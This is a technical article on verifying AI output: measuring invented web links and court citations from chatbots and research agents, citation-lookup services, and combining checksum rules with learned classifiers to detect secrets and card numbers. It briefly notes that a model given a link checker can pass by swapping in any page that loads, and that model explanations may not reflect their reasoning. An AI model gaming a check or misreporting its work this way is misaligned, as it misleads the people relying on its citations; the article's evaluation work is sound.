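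In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) applied this method to ten systems that search the web, including two research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. The table shows five of the ten.

| System | Links | Broken | Broken, no archived copy | Broken, archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
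| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |

Rao and colleagues count links without an archived copy as invented, which gives rates of 3% to 13% across the ten systems. They also report a higher rate for research agents than for ordinary chatbots with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots, so the difference may come from Gemini's agent alone. All ten systems are now at least a generation old.

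The paper's rates of invented links may be too high, although it describes them as lower bounds. The archive doesn't have every page, and a real page that it never saved looks invented once it goes offline. If the archive has only two thirds of the real pages that later went offline, then 9.9% of the links from OpenAI's agent were to such pages and only 0.2% were invented, instead of 3.5%. The rate of invented links for Gemini's agent would fall only to 10.7%. A missing archive copy is therefore reasonable grounds for a warning, but it doesn't prove that a particular link is invented.

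No archived copies were found for GPT-4o's broken links, which is also odd. The same was true of three other OpenAI models, and the four had about 110 broken links in total. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without retrieving them. Alternatively, the links may have contained a tracking tag such as `?utm_source=openai`, which OpenAI's search tools often add and which could make the archive search miss the page. A checker should remove such tags before searching.

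### Pages that refuse automated visitors

Treating every error as a broken link would produce many false alarms. In a second test with newer models, 17% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned a 403 error, many of them from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues did not count these links as broken. Counting them would have raised Claude's broken-link rate from 9.4% to about 26%.

To see what was behind such replies, the researchers reopened 600 unresolved links in an automated browser that displays pages as a person would see them. They judged 99.7% of the 403 links and 99.1% of the 429 links to be "not dead". The result for the 403 links is weaker than it sounds, because only 16% of them showed the actual page. The other 84% led to a paywall or another barrier on a working site, and an invented address on the same site might well lead to the same barrier. These links are therefore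 best recorded as "no answer", and for a journal article it is better to look up the DOI.

The opposite mistake comes from *soft 404* pages, which display a "not found" message but return a 200. Some sites also redirect every unknown address to their home page. A checker can test for this by requesting a random address on the same site, such as `/qzx81-no-such-page`. If the reply closely resembles the one for the cited link, the 200 is no evidence that the cited page exists. Comparing the page's title with the title in the citation also helps. The archive can also contain soft 404 pages, which make an invented address look like a dead one.

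Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link checker to use while writing. The share of broken links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of links still gave no clear result. A model can pass the check by replacing a broken link with any page that loads, so someone still has to confirm that the new page supports the claim.

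### How a court citation works

American lawyers cite a case by its place in a series of printed volumes called a reporter. The citation *Bush v. Gore*, 531 U.S. 98, 99–100 (2000) means that the case begins on page 98 of volume 531 of the *United States Reports*. The cited passage is on pages 99 and 100, and the court decided the case in 2000.

The open-source program eyecite extracts these parts from running text. According to *eyecite* (2021), it also standardises the reporter's abbreviation and makes a best guess at the names of the parties. The nonprofit Free Law Project, which helped develop eyecite, uses it in the lookup service of CourtListener, its free case-law database. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five possible results:

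| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has a matching case | 576 U.S. 644 |
| 300 | More than one case matches | 1 H. 150, which fits both an Ohio and a Hawaii reporter |
| 400 | No such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The citation is well formed, but the database has no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The service didn't look it up | The 251st citation in one request |

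The service looks up volume, reporter and page, so a citation can pass even if the case on that page has a different name. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* If the cases in a volume average five pages, one in five invented page numbers will be the first page of a real case.

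A checker has to compare the cited case name with the name in the database, much as a reference checker compares titles. It should expand abbreviations first, so that "Nat'l Gypsum" matches "National Gypsum", and then compare the court and the year. Searching the web for the case name is riskier, because judges who reprimand lawyers for inventing a case often quote the false citation in their decisions.

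### Invented cases in court filings

The problem became widely known in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since compiled a public database of similar decisions. It contained 206 decisions in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had grown by an average of more than four a day to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves.

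These numbers count court decisions, not invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, although it makes exceptions for some cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out filings that nobody checked, so the true number is certainly higher. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

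Newer models have not always invented fewer citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name and number didn't match. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

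### Real cases that the free databases lack

CourtListener's lookup covers 18.1 million citations, up from nearly ten million when Free Law Project (2024) launched it, but it still has gaps. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI checkers on excerpts from legal briefs and found that CourtListener had no match for 129 correct citations in the test set. That is roughly one in eight, since the test set makes up 30% of a collection with 3,392 correct citations.

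If one real citation in eight is missing from the database, most of the lookup's flags will be wrong, even for a model that invents many cases. If GPT-5.1 writes 1,000 citations, about 66 are invented and 934 are real. The lookup flags about 117 of the real ones, so even if it also catches all 66 invented ones, only 36% of its flags are correct. This is a rough estimate, because the database may cover the cases a model picks better or worse than those in the briefs.

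A reviewer for LawNext (2025) got a similar result after adding a few invented citations to a real brief and uploading it to CiteCheck, a tool that uses CourtListener. The tool caught the invented citations but also marked several valid ones as invalid.

How a checker treats a missing case strongly affects how many citations it wrongly flags. Of the 129 missing citations, the language model Qwen3.5 wrongly flagged 66% and GPT-5 24%. GPT-5 confirmed 24 citations through other searches and left 60 undecided. A lawyer can look up undecided cases in Westlaw, a commercial database, but people who represent themselves often can't access it.

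Some citations are particularly hard to check for free. A number such as "2019 WL 1396975" is Westlaw's own identifier, and cases cited this way are more likely to be missing from public collections. Free databases also often lack the page numbers of the printed volumes, so a checker can't confirm that a quotation is on the cited page. GPT-5 found only 18% of the wrong page references in the test.

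CanLII, Canada's free case law database, covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. A failed search for a recent Canadian case is therefore much stronger evidence that the case doesn't exist than a failed search for an American one.

### Completeness, openness and stability

| | Packages | Web addresses | US court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the register complete? | Yes, for public packages | No; web archives have only some pages | No; the free databases have gaps |
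| Can outsiders add entries? | Yes, within minutes | Yes, on their own sites | Rarely, since courts issue the decisions |
| Do entries stay the same? | Mostly, but owners can delete packages and strangers can register missing names | No; pages often move or disappear | Yes, and coverage grows |
| What does a failed lookup suggest? | The model invented the name, or the package is private | The page died, or the model invented it | The model invented the case, or the database lacks it |
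| What can still be wrong after a hit? | The package may be malicious | The page may be a soft 404 | The case may have another name |

How long a lookup result remains useful depends on what was checked. A detector can store a confirmed court citation indefinitely, because 576 U.S. 644 will always refer to the same case, but it should repeat failed searches as the database grows. It should check a package again just before installation, since an attacker may have registered the name after the model wrote the code. It should save a copy of a web page when it checks the link, because a link that works today may look invented later. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center estimate that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared.

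## Combining structural checks with learned classifiers

A checksum can't distinguish a card number from an order number that happens to pass, and a password has no format to check. A learned classifier can use the surrounding text, which often shows what such a string is, so many detectors combine rules with a classifier. How well the combination works depends on whether the two make different mistakes, and on whether a failed structural check can override strong evidence from the context.

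### Three arrangements

A structural check can run first, reducing a large volume of text to a list of candidates that a slower model then classifies. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TruffleHog's patterns to find possible secrets in code and a group of language-model agents to determine which are real.

The classifier can also come first. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracts legal citations from court judgments, and a filter then removes those it classifies as hallucinated. Of the 264 citations extracted from 50 judgments, 31 were hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these and 7 of the 233 valid citations, reducing the hallucinated share from 12% to under 1%.

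In the third arrangement, the structural check and the classifier both contribute to a single score or verdict. Argus also checks the format of each key, but it gives the result to a language model as evidence instead of rejecting the key automatically.

If a detector flags only what passes both stages, their order doesn't change the result, but it changes the cost. The second stage examines only the share s₁ that the first lets through, so the average cost per item is c₁ + s₁c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one item. Suppose a format rule costs almost nothing and passes 10% of 10,000 candidates, and a language model costs $0.004 per candidate. Running the rule first costs about $4, while running the model first costs about $40. In general, the stage with the lower cost per rejected item, c ÷ (1 − s), should go first.

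For references, Naser proposes starting with a small text classifier that takes less than a millisecond per citation and needs no database query. It flags low-scoring citations as likely hallucinations without further checks and passes the rest on to a comparison between several models, then a database lookup. This could avoid up to a third of the lookups on chatbot answers in which a third of the references are invented. It would avoid almost none on published papers, because nearly every reference is real and has to go through the later stages. A low score is weak grounds for accusing anyone, so a conference should look up those references too.

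### What two stages do to recall and false alarms

If both stages have to agree and their errors are independent, their rates multiply:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 conversations contained a card number, and Hsu and Berlin's detector raised about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. Suppose a Luhn test follows this classifier. For the table, we assume that 99% of the real numbers pass the test, because a few contain typing errors, and that 1 in 10 of the false ones pass.

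| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then Luhn |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| True alarms | 98 | 97 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 49% | 91% |

The Luhn test removes 90 false alarms but also rejects one real card number. Each further stage lowers recall, and five stages that each keep 97% of the real items keep only 86% when combined. A detector that flags an item when either of two stages does misses fewer real items, but its false alarms are nearly the sum of the two stages' false alarms.

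### When both stages make the same mistakes

Classifier errors and structural-check errors are often not independent. Mobile phone IMEI numbers look like card numbers, so a classifier may confuse the two, and every genuine IMEI passes the Luhn test. If 40 of the classifier's 100 false alarms were IMEI numbers, all 40 would pass the test, as would about 6 of the other 60. The detector would then raise 46 false alarms, rather than the 10 expected if the errors were independent, and its precision would be 68% instead of 91%.

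The correct formula replaces f₂ with the share of the *first stage's false positives* that pass the second stage. Without measuring that share, we know only that the combined false positive rate is between zero and 0.1%, the classifier's own rate. Recall is much more predictable in this example, staying between 96.6% and 97.6% however the errors overlap. A team that tests each stage separately may therefore estimate recall fairly well but badly misjudge the false positive rate.

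Published recall may also leave out the secrets that the first stage missed. Argus caught 94.6% of the real secrets in its main test, but the test set came from a TruffleHog scan, so it contained nothing that TruffleHog had missed. In the 2023 comparison by Basak and colleagues, TruffleHog found 52% of the distinct secrets. If that rate still held, the two stages together would find about 49% of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the later agents can't recover what the first stage overlooks.

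### Discarding a candidate or changing its score

Presidio, the open-source detector introduced earlier, takes a strict approach to checksums. The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows the order of its steps:

1. A pattern matches a string and gives it a starting score.
2. If the recogniser has a validation function, such as the Luhn test, a pass raises the score to the maximum of 1.0. A failure lowers it to the minimum of 0, and Presidio drops the match.
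3. Presidio raises the scores of the remaining matches if suitable context words appear nearby.
4. It removes matches that score below the user's threshold.

Step 2 therefore discards a card number with one mistyped digit before the words "my card number is" can count as evidence for it, and lowering the threshold won't recover it. A timestamp that fits the card pattern and happens to pass the check gets a score of 1.0, so raising the threshold won't remove it.

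In a 2022 bug report reproduced in Lightrun's *Mismatched scores returned from AnalyzerEngine*, Presidio analyzed the sentence "You can call my phone 907-882-3534" and scored the number 0.75 as a phone number and 1.0 as a British health service number. The digits happen to satisfy the health service's checksum. A program that masks both types would still hide the number, but one that blocks answers containing health service numbers and only logs phone numbers would wrongly block this answer.

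One of Presidio's maintainers replied that a checksum is "a pretty strong guarantee", but accepted that a phone number can pass another type's checksum by accident. That reasoning suits a CRC-32 better than the Luhn test. Bayes' rule shows what a Luhn result should do to a candidate's probability, using the same pass rates as in the worked example:

| Evidence from the context | Probability before Luhn | After a pass | After a failure |
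|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in a log file | 5% | 34% | 0.06% |
| Unclear | 50% | 91% | 1.1% |
| "My card number is" | 90% | 99% | 9% |

Presidio would give every number that passes the check a score of 1.0 and drop every number that fails. That score is far too high for the digits in the log file. The number in the bottom row still has a 9% chance of being a real card after it fails, well above the 1% minimum for silent redaction in the earlier example.

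Presidio's code allows a less strict rule. If the validation function returns no result, the match keeps its starting score, and context words can still raise it. A custom card recogniser could return no result when the Luhn test fails, so that a mistyped card number is kept if nearby text mentions a card. To give less weight to a passed checksum, a user can lower the maximum score, for example to 0.5, although this affects every type of identifier with a checksum. The project has since moved from Microsoft to a group called Data Privacy Stack, so newer versions may behave differently.

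Commercial products handle failed checks differently. According to Nightfall's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected*, the company's detector applies three tests before it calculates any score. A number must pass the Luhn check, have a valid combination of prefix and length, and begin with digits in a list of card issuers. Failing any test removes the number, whatever the threshold. The issuer list should remove many numbers that pass Luhn by chance, but the detector will miss real cards from a new issuer until someone updates the list. Pdftools' *Pattern recognizers* describes a setting that lets the customer decide whether a failed checksum rejects a match or only reduces its score.

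A detector can reasonably discard a candidate that fails a structural check if real items almost never fail it, as with GitHub tokens in the 2021 format. If people retype or partly mask the strings, or if the issuer may have changed its format, a failure should only lower the candidate's score.

### A classifier that leaves checksums to a later rule

Hsu and Berlin keep structural checks separate from the learned classifier. Their small model, with 141 million parameters, decides only whether the text presents a value as a certain type of identifier. For example, "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" should trigger a card alert even though the number fails the Luhn check, but "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" should not, even though that number passes.

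Having the classifier ignore validity keeps partly masked numbers available for review. It also leaves validity checks to fixed rules at a later stage, which can apply checksums and issuer formats more reliably because these differ between countries and change over time. This seems better than teaching a model arithmetic, since a company can correct a checksum rule in minutes without retraining anything.

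To train the model, Hsu and Berlin took about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets and relabelled them all with GPT-5 Mini. Their instructions define what counts as each of the 12 types of identifier and how much context it needs. They also relabelled two benchmarks this way and compared the new labels with the originals. In one of them, AI4Privacy, the labels changed greatly in five categories: card numbers, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and tax numbers. Between 59% and 86% of the positives in these categories appeared only in the original labels.

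Many of these examples contain nothing that shows what the string represents. AI4Privacy labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but it could be a ticket number. Words that name the category, such as "passport" or "SSN", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that both sets of labels marked positive, but in only 0.24% of those that the new labels rejected.

The new labels are not always right. Hsu and Berlin had two newer language models review 50 disagreements from each of the five categories. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with the new labels in 68% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 72%. In one disputed example, the only clue was a number in the Swiss social security format. GPT-5 Mini had not treated the number as sufficient context, but a simple format rule would have recognised it.

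The choice of labels affects which half of a combined detector looks better, because the original labels favor programs that flag anything in the right format and the new ones favor programs that use context. AI4Privacy is also a poor test of a later Luhn stage. One card number that Hsu and Berlin quote from it, 6518154446209804, has a Luhn total of 76 and fails. A Luhn test would drop it, and the benchmark would count that as a missed card.

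The model's operating point also has to be set carefully. The 100,000 real conversations used for the 0.1% limit come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Because the limit applies to each category separately, the 12 categories together could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations. The conversations also had to be labeled first, because 0.41% of them contain genuine phone numbers. If every flag had counted as false, even a perfect phone-number detector would have exceeded the limit.

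### Judging a value by how the code uses it

Passwords have no fixed format for a structural check to test, and the same string can be a real password in one file and sample text in another. GitHub added its language-model verifier for such cases. Its detection of provider tokens, which have recognisable formats, already had high precision.

GitHub first extracts a few facts about how the code uses the value and sends the model those instead of the whole file. For example, it checks whether the code assigns the value to a variable and later passes that variable to a database client, a login header or a cloud service. A random label that the code never uses to log in to anything is probably harmless. GitHub found that sending entire files added noise and cost, and that most false alarms could be resolved from a single file.

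The verifier removed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. GitHub's post gives the sample size as "hundreds" of alerts in one place and 1,500 in another. The 1,500 figure is at best rounded, since no whole number of alerts out of 1,500 gives 75.76%. This uncertainty hardly affects the result, because even a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

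Testing on known false alerts doesn't measure the share of real secrets that the model rejects, which GitHub left out, and even a small share matters. Suppose that half of 1,000 alerts are real, a review costs $3 and a missed secret costs $300, as in the earlier examples. Removing 75.76% of the 500 false alerts saves about $1,140. If the model rejected even 1% of the real secrets, those five misses would cost $1,500. If only 100 of the 1,000 alerts were real, the model could reject almost 7% of them before the losses exceeded the savings.

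The Argus experiments measured both kinds of error and how much each type of context helps. The main test had 97 candidate secrets, a little over half of them real. Wang and colleagues first gave the agents only the string and the results of the format and placeholder checks, then added the surrounding text, and finally information on which other files use the secret.

| Evidence | False candidates flagged | Real secrets missed |
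|---|---|---|
| The string and the fixed checks | 19 | 4 |
| Surrounding text added | 15 | 7 |
| Use elsewhere in the project added | 2 | 3 |

These counts follow from the paper's percentages. For the first two rows, the paper's precision and recall fit 97 candidates only if correct rejections count as true positives, so the error counts are a safer comparison. They suggest that the surrounding text alone helped very little, while information about the rest of the project made a large difference. For example, a private key in a test folder looks the same as a real one, and telling them apart requires checking which program loads the key.

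A coding agent working inside a project has this information, but a detector that sees only a chatbot's answer does not, so the detector's results will probably be closer to the middle row.

Argus's 96% precision also depends on the unusually high share of real secrets in the test. When Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 ordinary TruffleHog alerts by hand, fewer than 3.4% were real. At that base rate and with the same error rates, about 41% of the alerts Argus kept would be correct. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two false alarms.

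### Fixed filters before a web search

RefChecker, one of the five reference checkers in the earlier comparison, puts a language model between two sets of rules. According to the documentation by Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the program first looks up each reference in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology. A fixed filter then marks a reference as suspicious if any of these conditions holds:

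- None of the five databases contains it.
- Fewer than 60% of the cited authors match the real paper. This applies only to references with at least three authors.
- Its DOI or arXiv number belongs to another paper.
- Its web address is broken or leads to another paper.

A wrong year or a different version of the venue is not enough to make a reference suspicious. Only suspicious references go to a language model, which must search the web for a page about the work itself. A mention in another paper's bibliography doesn't count. If the model classifies the work as probably real, the program compares the title, authors and year on that page with the reference, so the model's output alone can't clear it. The final verdict is that fabrication is likely, unlikely or uncertain.

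The documentation's sample output, from a check of the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", shows why the web search is useful. It lists 15 references that the databases could not confirm. The paper is older than today's chatbots, so a tool that treated every failed lookup as a model's invention would have been wrong about all 15. The sample also reports an author error because the paper cites Minh-Thang Luong and the database lists the same person as "Thang Luong".

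The filter also limits what the model can catch. A reference with a real title, a working identifier and two invented authors passes all four conditions. RefChecker should still report the wrong authors as an ordinary error, but it wouldn't search for evidence of fabrication. The language model that reads the bibliography can also introduce errors. According to the documentation, GPT-4o may invent DOIs at this step, which could make a genuine reference look suspicious.

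*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker on accepted papers from four conferences. It counted a reference as a likely fabrication only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. About one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two likely fabrications. Such figures need manual confirmation because RefChecker wrongly flagged half of the genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although that test used a broader definition of a problem.

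### Cost, repeatability, explanations and privacy

Rules are by far the cheapest option. Argus took 42 seconds and about two cents per candidate. At that rate, checking the 1.9 million strings that TruffleHog wrongly flagged as possible GitHub tokens in *Keys on Doormats* one at a time would cost over $40,000 and take two and a half years. Small classifiers are much faster. Hsu and Berlin's model processed about 60 inputs per second on one graphics card, or 100,000 in half an hour. OpenAI's Privacy Filter would need more than four and a half hours for the same number.

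Language models can still be cheap compared with manual checking. One of the conference scans by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents per paper. At that price, checking the roughly 19,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 would cost less than $800, whereas checking the flagged citations by hand just once takes about 450 hours.

A rule always gives the same verdict on the same string, but a language model's verdict can vary between runs and can change when its developer updates it. Wang and colleagues ran Argus five times and report only small fluctuations, but those runs don't show how later versions of the model would behave. A team can reduce the problem by pinning the model version, storing each reply and rerunning a set of known cases before every update. However, models can handle wording that no rule covers, though not equally well in every language. A checksum works the same way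 in English, Hindi and Telugu. On three types of identifier, including card numbers, Hsu and Berlin's model found every agreed example in English but only about 65% in the other two languages.

Anyone can also check the reason for a rule's verdict, such as that a number fails the Luhn check because its total is 64, which is not a multiple of 10. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. The link RefChecker returns is more useful than its explanation, because an author or editor can open it to see whether the work exists. For a leaked password, the equivalent evidence is the line of code that uses it to log in.

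Using a model judge may also expose the data that the detector is supposed to protect. RefChecker can use a local model to extract references, but its search for fabrications requires a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft's Azure, which then receives part of an unpublished bibliography. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a program that runs offline on an ordinary laptop and checks a paper in seconds. The program avoids the privacy problem, but it missed 15 of the 33 faulty references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

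For secrets with a known format, a detector can avoid much of this exposure by checking the string with a rule, replacing it with a label such as "[possible Stripe key]", and sending only the surrounding text to the model. This works less well for passwords, because the string itself may be the best evidence that it is harmless, as with "changeme". A small classifier running on the company's own machines is a better choice for passwords.

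## Measuring what a check removes and what it loses

The false alarms that get past a check are easy to count, but the real secrets it discards raise no alert. To measure how many false alarms the check removes and how many real secrets it loses, a team has to examine a sample of what it discarded.

### Sampling both piles

1. Log every candidate with its type, the verdict of each check and the version of each rule. Run all the checks even after one has failed, or the log won't show where they overlap. The log will contain real secrets, so encrypt it and delete it after the labelling.
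2. Decide what counts as real before anyone labels anything. A revoked key or a test card number could go either way, and Hsu and Berlin's relabelling showed how far such choices can move a recall figure.
3. For each type of string, draw one random sample from the candidates the check kept and another from those it discarded.
4. Mix the two samples and have people label them without seeing the verdicts. Give some items to two people to find out how often they agree.
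5. Calculate precision from the first sample and recall from both, and report an interval with each.

Sampling by type matters because a mixed sample contains very few alerts of the rare types. If 100 of 10,000 discarded alerts are possible Stripe keys, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Those three may reveal a rule that rejects every genuine key, but probably not one that rejects a tenth of them. Labeling all 100 would be better.

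Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the calculation for searches of large document collections, and it works equally well here:

real items kept = items kept × share real in the kept sample

real items lost = items discarded × share real in the discarded sample

recall = real items kept ÷ (real items kept + real items lost)

This is the recall of the check alone. To find secrets the first stage missed, a team has to label a random sample of complete outputs, or plant known strings and count how many the detector catches.

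### When the sample contains no losses

Suppose a check keeps 500 alerts and discards 10,000. The team labels 200 of the kept alerts and finds 160 real ones, a precision of 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%), so the check has kept about 400 real alerts. The team then labels 300 of the discarded alerts and finds no real ones.

The formula now gives a recall of 100%, but the check may still have lost many real cases. If 100 of the discarded alerts were real, each would have a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, and the sample would miss all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The sample therefore can't rule out a loss of 100 real cases, or about 1% of the pile. If the check kept 400 real cases and lost 100, recall would be 80%.

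If a sample of n items contains no losses, the loss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). The table gives more exact limits for the same pile.

| Discarded alerts labelled, none real | Real alerts that may still be lost | Lowest plausible recall | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 950 | 30% | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 100 | 80% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 28 | 93% | 50 hours |
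| 3,000 | 8 | 98% | 150 hours |

The estimated recall is 100% in every row. As Webber points out, this gives developers who test their own work a reason to keep the sample small, since a larger one might reveal a loss. A single real alert among the 300 would represent about 33 in the pile and lower the estimate to 92%.

Webber also works through a search that returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it does not return, so its true recall is 25%. Sampling 100 documents from each group gives an average recall estimate of 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant, and the estimate is 100%.

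Lawyers who search documents for lawsuits have argued about this for years. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin of error several times larger than advertised. A sample of 385 can estimate a share of all items to within five percentage points, but only the real items in the sample can be used to estimate recall. If 500 of the 10,500 alerts in the example were real, a sample of 385 from the whole set would include only about 18 of them. With a true recall of 80%, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

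The sample size of 2,399 has a similar origin. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), it is enough to estimate *elusion*, the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile, to within two percentage points. For 10,000 discarded alerts, two points is 200 alerts, half as many as the real alerts the check kept. The margin shrinks when losses are rare, so it is more useful to report how many real alerts may have been lost than to report the sample size.

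### Choosing an interval and a passing grade

The textbook interval assumes a symmetrical bell curve, so it often fails for recall, where losses are rare and the value can't exceed 100%. Webber recommends a simulation instead. A program repeatedly draws plausible numbers of real items for each pile, given the samples, and calculates recall each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is roughly 83% to 100% in the example. The lower end differs a little from the table's 80% because the two methods use different assumptions.

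Beskorovainyi (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, which tests programs that replace personal data with placeholders. Beskorovainyi usually computed intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on thousands of random resamples. If the original sample contains no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval shrinks to a single point. In such cases, Beskorovainyi reports a lower limit of 0.025^(1/n) for the success rate, where n is the number of items. With 300 items the limit is 98.8%, so the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. This is slightly stricter than the rule of three because it matches the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval.

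The same study sensibly counts a tool as meeting a threshold only if the whole interval lies on the right side of it, and as failing only if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. If a team requires its check to keep 95% of real alerts, the result from the sample of 300 is undetermined. Settling it would take about 1,300 labelled discards with no real alerts among them, or about 65 hours of work.

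These calculations assume that items are independent, and often they aren't. If one developer pasted the same key into 50 files, a sample may contain it many times and look more informative than it is. The simplest remedy is to sample distinct strings. Beskorovainyi resamples whole documents, so that several values from one document don't count as separate evidence.

Teams can also sample more heavily where losses are most likely, which finds faults faster but leaves a looser upper limit on the total loss. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 discarded alerts have a word such as "card" or "password" beside them. If 15 of 150 sampled from this group are real, the check has lost about 50 real alerts there, and the team can use the examples to see which rule to repair. But if the team uses its other 150 labels on the remaining 9,500 alerts and finds no real ones, as many as 190 of those alerts could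 still be real.

### Tests that contain only false alarms

GitHub tested its language-model verifier only on confirmed false alarms, so a program that discarded every alert would have got a perfect score, and the test could not measure how many real secrets the verifier would discard.

Suppose two checks each remove 76% of known false alarms, but the first rejects no real secrets and the second rejects one in ten. A test that uses only known false alarms would score them equally. Confirmed false alarms may also be easier to remove than the rest, because customers probably close the obvious ones first. To measure lost secrets, a company with records of how customers resolved alerts could build a second test set from alerts where the customer revoked the secret, since those are likely to be real.

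### Synthetic numbers and checksums

Real card numbers are too sensitive to share, so most public tests use synthetic ones. A Luhn check's apparent recall on synthetic numbers depends mostly on how they were generated.

| Source of the card numbers | Share that pass Luhn | What the test seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| A generator that computes the check digit | 100% | Luhn loses nothing |
| Random digits | About 10% | Luhn loses nine cards in ten |
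| Real messages, including typing errors | Unknown until someone counts | The actual loss |

Pdftools' *Detection accuracy* describes a test of the company's product on 50,000 synthetic documents from Nvidia's Nemotron-PII dataset. The product missed 5.6% of the labelled card numbers, but some of those numbers failed the Luhn test and so could not be real cards. It also seemed to miss a third of the bank identifier codes, many of which contained country codes that don't exist. After reviewing the errors one by one, Pdftools blamed the dataset for 41% of the misses and 55% of the false alarms, and raised its overall recall figure from 94.8% to 96.9%.

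The complaint about the data is fair, but the adjusted figures probably overstate the product's accuracy. The company describes reviewing only the product's errors, and its count of 399,967 correct detections did not change. If some of those detections matched wrong labels, a full review would have led to corrections that lowered the score as well as ones that raised it. The adjusted figures also don't count as errors cases where the product and the dataset merely follow different conventions.

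Data in which every number is valid has the opposite fault, because it can't show how many mistyped numbers a strict check would miss. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of leaks between AI agents, generates only card numbers that satisfy Luhn, which suits its purpose but leaves this loss unmeasured. Beskorovainyi tries to cover both cases with a generator that makes valid identifiers, then rewrites about one in eight in words, with dots or with one wrong digit. The measured loss therefore depends on a proportion the author chose. A team can get a better measure by counting how often numbers that people present as card numbers in its own logs fail the Luhn check.

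Synthetic data is easy to mistake for real data. *AgentLeak* lists a dataset from ai4privacy as "real-world data" for checking its detectors, but *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes the same dataset as text generated from templates. *REDACT* (2026), a test set covering 25 languages, notes that nobody has yet measured whether detectors rank the same on its synthetic records as on real ones. Public collections of real personal data are too narrow for the comparison. The ranking can change, as it did when Mishra moved from constructed lines to real code.

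### Card patterns without a checksum

*Veil-Then-Reveal*, published in October 2026, replaces personal data in a prompt with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the model's reply. Its detector includes a card recogniser that applies the Luhn test. Elmahallawy and colleagues then added patterns that accept any 13 to 19 digits in a row, even if they fail the test. They say they did this because the detector's language model may miss some forms in text from many countries.

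With the patterns, recall for card, phone and Social Security numbers combined rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. This rise doesn't show that the Luhn test caused the earlier misses, because the patterns also cover phone and Social Security numbers, and the results don't separate the three types. Without the patterns, recall varied from 42.9% to 79.0% depending on which of four language models the detector used, although the Luhn test was the same each time.

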